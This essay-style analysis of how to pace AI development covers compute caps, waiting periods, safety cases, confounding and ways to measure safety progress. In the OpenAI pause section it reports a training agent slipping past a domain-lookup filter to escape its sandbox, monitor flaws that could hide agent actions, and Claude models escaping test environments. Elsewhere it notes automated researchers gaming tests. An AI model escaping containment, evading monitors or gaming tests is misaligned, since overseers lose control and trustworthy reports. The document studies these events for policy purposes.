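With a waiting period, researchers have to work with older models. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A company using three-month-old models would then work at 71 percent of the speed it could reach with its newest ones. If research speed doubled every month, the company would work at only 12.5 percent of the speed possible with its newest models. A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a large effect during an intelligence explosion.

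A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capability research would slow that research immediately, but the effect would fade as the company's total compute grew. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. By Gan's square-root rule, a 15 percent cap would reduce its research to just under half speed. If its total compute doubled every six months, though, in about a year it would have as much research compute as before the cap. A cap set at a fixed amount of compute would hold it back for longer. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests limiting capability research to 10 percent of the compute companies have at the end of 2026, or allowing none.

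elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives another argument for caps, which is that extra compute for experiments explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80 percent.

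Both kinds of limit depend on knowing what a company does with its compute. A company could obey a waiting period in its monitored data centers while using its newest model for research elsewhere. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report their compute use and have outside auditors check the reports.

Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all its compute, a company under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent for capability research. Its research would then go 18 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow, according to the square-root rule. Auditors would also have to separate capability research from safety research, and Dean and Larsen admit that this distinction has no crisp definition.

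A **safety-case rule** would block a model until its developer convinced outside auditors that it was safe. The length of the delay would depend on the auditors' decisions. If they approved everything, the rule would gain no time, and if no developer could make a convincing case, it could stop development for years. In August the AI Futures Project called a good version of such a rule ideal, because it would slow companies only when that reduced risk. It also warned that the rule would take longer to prepare and would be harder to carry out well.

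Westover, writing for the same group in November, opposes relying on it now. Nobody knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Even if auditors judged every deployment correctly, thieves could still steal a model before its release. Westover also thinks a promise to stop later is hard to believe. Slowing down now would show rivals that a company is serious, and waiting for an alarming result may leave too little time to negotiate.

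### What Anthropic has done

Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic is trying only a 14-day version.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was not responding to a particular incident. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

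In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial." Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this modeled figure is slightly low. The transfer of staff may do more for safety than those extra days.

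Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost unbelievably inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic can no longer stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's longest estimate for the same measure is a third of that, because in practice researchers would keep working with the previous model.

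Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible so that the United States can negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the Project would want development to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing its lead.

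Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too. He considers even the best practices Anthropic offers for them to copy "woefully inadequate."

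### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom fears that pausing too early will discredit later pauses. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that an early pause prevents people from learning when the most important period will come. The paper recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a rising cap or a variable tax. The AI Futures Project replies that early practice makes later slowdowns easier and that a government waiting for the right milestone may miss it.

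A pause could also lead to a burst of progress when it ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this requires that the restrictions end suddenly or are evaded, and that AI can largely catch up to where it would have been. A cap that rises gradually avoids the first condition. Catching up is less likely if researchers need to run many experiments in sequence, because extra chips cannot replace all the time those experiments take.

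wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite, that AI development might never recover. Investors supply much of the money behind recent progress, and once they lose confidence, restarting would be difficult. A pause would then probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

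Companies could still earn money from existing models under a compute cap, so a cap should frighten investors less than a complete halt would. If investment did collapse, compute would grow more slowly, which by Gan's reasoning would make a mutual pause easier to sustain.

Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume in a worse position. That could happen if only careful developers stopped, or if they used the time badly. Scher and colleagues want every country to join a pause. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years.

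### Agreements between companies

Companies might slow down sooner if they could agree to do it together. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

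A company can still slow down alone, and companies can jointly ask for a law. They could also publish audited reports of their risks or compute use, and each could then decide how to respond. The AI Futures Project suggests that rivals who trusted one another's risk assessments might slow down a little at a time, though this would be fragile because any of them could start racing again. Even publishing reports could raise antitrust questions if the companies also exchanged promises. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid that problem, but American companies would still need to know what China would do.

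## How the dependence could be tested

Companies and governments choosing among these limits are mostly guessing how much a month of delay would improve safety. Even comparing many worlds with long and short intervals could mislead them, because whatever makes an interval long may also affect safety.

### Separating time from caution

Suppose 40 worlds have long intervals. In 30 of them, the interval is long because cautious governments slowed AI down, and 60 percent of these worlds avoid catastrophe. In the other 10, it is long because the research was hard, and 30 percent avoid catastrophe. That makes 18 + 3 = 21 worlds out of 40, or 52.5 percent. Only 20 percent of worlds with short intervals avoid catastrophe, so a long interval seems to raise the chance of avoiding it by 32.5 percentage points.

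Suppose that lengthening the interval in a short world, without making anyone more cautious, would raise its chance of success from 20 percent to 30 percent. Time then accounts for 10 points of the gap between long and short worlds. The other 22.5 points arise because most long worlds have cautious governments, which might also inspect companies or stop them from releasing a system that failed its tests.

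In statistical terms, caution is a confounder. Vovk and Wang (2026) describe the general problem in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*. Researchers want to know what happens to Y if someone sets X to a chosen value, but they have only observed X and Y, and a third variable, Z, affects both. Here, X is the length of the interval, Y is whether the world avoids catastrophe, and Z is caution.

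The usual remedy is to compare long and short intervals only among worlds with cautious governments. If the worlds with short intervals succeed 35 percent of the time, extra time raises the success rate by 25 percentage points under a cautious government but by only 10 points otherwise. The effect of extra time may therefore depend on how cautious the government is. The comparison may also be impossible, because every cautious government might slow AI down, leaving no cautious worlds with short intervals.

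Confounding can also make a long interval look harmful even when it helps. Suppose alignment is hard in half of all worlds and easy in the other half, and a long interval adds 15 points in both.

| | Success with a short interval | Success with a long interval | Share of worlds where governments slow AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Alignment is easy | 70% | 85% | 20% |

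Governments in this example slow AI down mostly where it behaves badly. As a result, 37 percent of the worlds with long intervals succeed, compared with 58 percent of those with short ones. This gap doesn't show that long intervals cause failure, just as the higher death rate among intensive care patients doesn't show that intensive care causes their deaths.

In reality there is one world, and it will go through the interval once. Researchers therefore have to use less direct methods.

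### Asking forecasters

Even a perfect forecaster can give a misleading answer if the question is badly worded. In the example with cautious governments, such a forecaster would correctly put the chance of success at 52.5 percent if the interval is long and 20 percent if it is short. A government that took the difference to be the benefit of delay would expect more than three times the true benefit.

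Better questions specify why the interval is long. Forecasters could estimate the chance of catastrophe in each of these cases:

1. Developers are able to reach superintelligence a year after AGI, and they do.
2. They are able to reach it in a year, but governments make them wait three more.
3. They go as fast as they can, but the research takes four years.
4. They are able to reach it in a year, but an earthquake destroys the most advanced chip factories and delays them by three years.

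In the third case, forecasters may infer that alignment is hard too. In the second, they learn that governments are cautious, which would be good news even without the delay. An earthquake would give them no information about how hard alignment is or how cautious governments are, though it would also leave safety researchers short of chips. The second case would be cleanest if a coin toss decided whether the governments' rule took effect, since the result would not depend on how cautious anyone is.

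The dates from Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate delay, so a late date unambiguously means that the research is hard. The AI Futures Project's example of assessors cutting the risk from 75 to 40 percent is also close to the right form for a test, since it compares the same takeoff with and without a policy.

Existing public questions are less specific. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how long after a weak form of AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. The median answer was 42 months in late 2024, 30 months by mid-2025 and about 33 months that autumn. The forecasts were very uncertain. In mid-2025 the middle half ran from 8 months to 10 years, and the chance of more than 50 years was put at 12 percent. These figures all predate the acceleration of 2026.

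A related question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), concerned the first superintelligent oracle and had a median of 22 months in autumn 2025. Neither question covers why the interval would be long or whether it would end well.

Forecasts for different questions may be inconsistent with each other. In the forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one person was confused that Metaculus's dates for weak and strong AI were 11 years apart when superintelligence was supposed to follow the first AGI by about 10 months. Someone replied that the forecasts were inconsistent, as people had pointed out before. A commenter also said that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods for events with no base rate.

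Surveys of experts, such as those Gan cites, have a similar limitation if respondents estimate only the overall risk. Two researchers could both say 10 percent even if one thinks an extra year would halve the risk and the other thinks it would make no difference.

Forecasts can also affect what happens. If a warning about short intervals persuades governments to slow down, the catastrophe may never come, and the warning will look wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts in such situations, such as climate scientists' predictions of temperature under several levels of pollution. But a conditional forecast may also influence which condition comes about. If people prevent a one-year interval because they believe it would be fatal, that belief can't be tested.

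No one can be rewarded for correctly predicting a catastrophe that kills everyone. A commenter on a forum post about the scenario *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but accepted that such a bet doesn't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI. Forecasters could instead predict something that will be known within a year, such as how well a model will do on a secret safety test after six more months of research. Their record on such questions would give some reason to trust or distrust their predictions about catastrophe.

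### Measuring the safety yield

As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Researchers could measure a related quantity, which is how well teams remove a model's faults when given different amounts of time, staff and AI help. They would assign these amounts at random and start every team with the same version of the model throughout the study. A separate group would write the test problems and keep them secret until the end, because a team that can see its score may learn to game the test, as Anthropic's automated researchers did.

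| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| 10 people for one month, and 10 people for six | The value of more time |
| 60 people for one month, and 10 people for six | Whether staff can replace time |
| The same team size and time, with and without AI | How much AI speeds up safety research |
| The same comparison on a capability task | Whether AI speeds up capability research more |
| The finished methods on the next model | How much knowledge carries over |

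Suppose the model misbehaves on 20 percent of the secret problems at the start, 12 percent after three months of work, and 7.2 percent after six. The researchers have removed about 16 percent of the remaining misbehavior each month. If the last figure is 10 percent instead, progress has slowed to about 6 percent a month in the second half of the study. If Bostrom is right about the safety windfall, progress should slow in this way, so the experiment could provide evidence for or against his claim, at least for current models.

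The researchers could measure how much protection carries over by applying the six-month methods to a stronger model. In the slower case, misbehavior in the old model fell from 20 percent to 10 percent. If the stronger model misbehaves on 30 percent of problems without the methods and 21 percent with them, the share of protection that carried over is ln(30/21)/ln(20/10) = 0.51, or about half.

Short experiments would not be precise enough for policy. In Gan's scenario, no rule can keep both promises if the yield is below about 4.8 percent a month, and the fitted yield is 8.3 percent. If the model got 100 problems wrong at the start, after one month it would still get 95 of them wrong at the lower yield and 92 at the higher one, a difference that could easily be luck. After six months the numbers would be 74 and 59. Teams also differ in skill, so the study would need several teams in each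 group. Six months is already twice the shortest intervals that people worry about, so the study would have to start well before AGI.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up work. According to Lifland and colleagues, a METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low, partly because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4 times as fast. A safety experiment could also underestimate AI's effect if the researchers who rely most on AI refuse to join the group that works without it. Organizers would have to record who refused, and perhaps pay people enough to accept either group.

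Biased surveys can still show a trend. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the estimated gain over working without AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always exaggerate this gain by the same factor, the true gain also grew twelvefold. Lifland and colleagues use this reasoning for coding, and a company could extend it to safety by asking its safety researchers every few months how much AI speeds up their work.

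Both the level and the growth of the speed-up matter. If AI makes coding 2 times as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, and the part above 1 doubles every five months for both, then safety research will be only 6.7 times as fast as it was without AI when coding is 20 times as fast. Safety research's speed-up falls from about two thirds of coding's to about a third, even though AI's contribution to each grows at the same rate.

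These measurements cover only faults that somebody thought to test for. Removing half of those faults may remove half the hazard, or hardly any of it if the danger comes from an AI that behaves well until it can take over. The experiment could still provide evidence against the view that extra time would be very productive. If skilled teams with six months and plenty of AI help could barely improve a model on unfamiliar problems, it would be hard to argue that a six-month pause would do much more.

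### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

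OpenAI announced the wider halt on September 25, and training resumed on October 1. The whole episode lasted 11 days, but some of the work may have stopped for less time. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own programs on other people's systems. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent. In Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's head of safety systems says the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

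Most of this work was on containment, which prevents an AI from escaping but does not stop it from trying. The training reward already penalized what the agent did on September 20. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with more alignment measures, so any gain in alignment would appear in the new model's behavior.

It is also unclear how much of the work needed a pause. OpenAI would surely have closed the gap in its filter anyway. The benefit of the pause is whatever the company found or fixed sooner than it would have if training had continued, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that was.

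The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that under the new procedures, monitors should raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and staff must stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September the alarm came within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. This small comparison suggests that the August work may have improved detection, but it had not closed the gap through which the agent escaped.

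Researchers could test whether a pause helped by comparing the number of attempted escapes per million hours of agent activity before and after it, with the same kind of monitoring and similar tasks in both periods. Raw incident counts would not show this, because a company that watches more of its agents will catch more of them misbehaving, even if they have improved. Monitoring can change in this way: EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

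Two independent teams could also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about 5. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy ones.

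The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. Reuters reports that OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Outside testers could repeat the attacks to check whether the patches work, and try new ones to see whether OpenAI had learned anything more general.

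OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Checking this would require rivals to publish comparable, dated measurements. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has published how its own scores changed over time, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wants perplexity to be a shared metric.

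If all companies tested their models on the same text, observers could estimate how much of its lead a company lost by pausing. For example, if OpenAI was 20 days ahead of a rival before the pause and 12 days ahead after it, and the rival's pace had not changed, the pause shortened OpenAI's lead by eight days. A few months later, OpenAI might have regained those days. An 11-day halt is so short that ordinary variation between training runs could hide its effect.

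The pause is even weaker evidence about a year-long halt. Staff responding to an escape will fix the most urgent problems first, so the first 11 days may be unusually productive. A year might also allow research that nobody could begin in 11 days.

### Finding what reverses a model's conclusion

Even if a model's figure for how much safety improves each month is an assumption, researchers can use the model to find which assumptions matter most. They can change one assumption at a time until the conclusion reverses, then look for evidence about that assumption.

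| Conclusion | What would reverse it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Going at half speed is safer in the earlier four-step example | Research that removes less than about 6 percent of the hazard a month | How quickly faults on secret tests disappear |
| Learning first keeps both of Gan's promises at the fitted yield | Half of early knowledge going out of date | How well methods work on the next model |
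| A late pause does more harm than good | Switching off most copies of the paused model | How much safety research needs the model running |
| People now alive do best with a short pause after AGI | Giving real weight to future generations | None, because this is a question of values |

Changing one assumption at a time can make a conclusion look more secure than it is. In the four-step example, the 6 percent threshold rises to about 9 percent if the system in use is twice as dangerous per month as assumed. A measured yield of 7 percent would exceed the first threshold but not the second, so interpreting it would also require an estimate of the state hazard.

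Models with near-term predictions can be checked sooner. When Lifland and colleagues compared *AI 2027* with events up to August 2026, they found that AI was progressing about 70 to 90 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development that takes 18 months in the scenario would take 20 to 26 months.

Their simplest model of coding also makes numerical predictions. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were that AI made coding at AI companies twice as fast and that the gain over coding without AI doubled every five months. Coding should then be three times as fast as without AI by January 2027 and five times as fast by June. If it is not, at least one of his estimates was wrong. A similar model of safety research could be checked in the same way, long before anyone built superintelligence.

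### Rehearsing the decision

Scenario exercises are used to find out what people would do if stopping meant giving up an enormous prize, which neither models nor laboratory experiments show. Participants take roles, such as the head of an AI company or a national security adviser, and respond to a crisis as it develops. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a written scenario that follows AI from early agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers decided what everyone would do, whereas players in an exercise might do something the writers had not thought of.

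To test how the interval affects incentives, organizers could run the same simulated crisis many times and change only the length of the interval. In every session, the leading company would discover that its AGI had deceived its testers. The organizers would tell half the groups, chosen at random, that superintelligence was three months away at full speed, and tell the other half that it was three years away. They would then record how many of the leading companies continued development.

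If 14 of 20 companies carried on in the short version and 8 of 20 in the long one, that would suggest that a short interval raises the share that carry on by about 30 percentage points. But with so few groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 points, and a single session, however dramatic, would be even weaker evidence.

Exercises are better at revealing practical problems. Players may discover that nobody knows who has authority to stop a training run, or that a government can't tell whether a rival has stopped. OpenAI could rehearse its rule about unexplained alarms with a fictional run that had cost a billion dollars and was two days from finishing. If staff kept finding reasons to wait longer than 30 minutes, the company would learn that the rule was weaker than it looked.

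Players in a simulation exercise don't lose their jobs or fortunes when they pause AI development, and some may behave more responsibly because others are watching. Organizers also decide how dangerous the AI is and whether safety research works, so an exercise in which the patient companies survive is no evidence that patience makes real AI safer.

### Behavior that would count against each claim

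Claims about incentives are easy to defend if every action fits them. For example, a company might speed up because it is afraid of its rivals or slow down because it is afraid of its own AI. People can make these claims testable by saying in advance what they would not expect to see.

| Claim | Behavior that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Getting rich from AGI makes people less eager to go on | A developer far ahead of its rivals puts more into capability research as its profits grow |
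| Companies race mainly because of their rivals | A company keeps going at full speed after inspectors confirm that its rivals have stopped |
| Pressure grows as AI does more of the research | Leading companies accept longer delays as their models get better at research |
| Visible danger makes winning less attractive | Companies leave their plans unchanged after serious failures in their own systems |
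| One company's restraint encourages others | Rivals speed up, or change nothing until a law forces them to |
| An early pause discredits later ones | Companies that paused early pause again more readily at the next warning |
| Comfortable leaders keep postponing superintelligence | They go ahead once it meets the conditions they set beforehand |

Events in 2026 provide weak evidence on a few of these. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September halt was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expects to "hit pause" again. The first halt evidently did not prevent a second. But both were short and followed embarrassing incidents, while Bostrom is concerned about long pauses that seem to achieve nothing.

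The evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to slow down is mixed. After OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later took steps to slow down, but by then a review of more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs had found three cases of Claude models escaping their test environments, as 北京商报 reports. Anthropic might therefore have been responding to its own failures rather than to OpenAI's example. President Donald Trump told reporters shortly after meeting China's leader that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

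Companies' statements about their motives are limited evidence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but also calls for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. Both a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and one that mainly wanted its rivals to slow down would make this argument.

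Actions that use a company's resources are more informative. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and The Next Web reports that the company will not bill customers for it. If monitoring covered all of OpenAI's capability research, the same compute would support only 83 percent as much of that research. Capability research would then go about 9 percent slower, by Gan's square-root rule.

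A company can have more than one motive for a safety pause, even if the pause loses it money. In September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint pause with rivals, heavy use of the new Astra model had left the company short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company short of compute gives up less by pausing, since it can use the spare chips to serve customers. Audited records of compute use would help outsiders judge its motives. If nearly all the freed compute went to paying customers, the shortage would be a good explanation for the pause, but if much of it went to safety research, concern about safety would be more likely.
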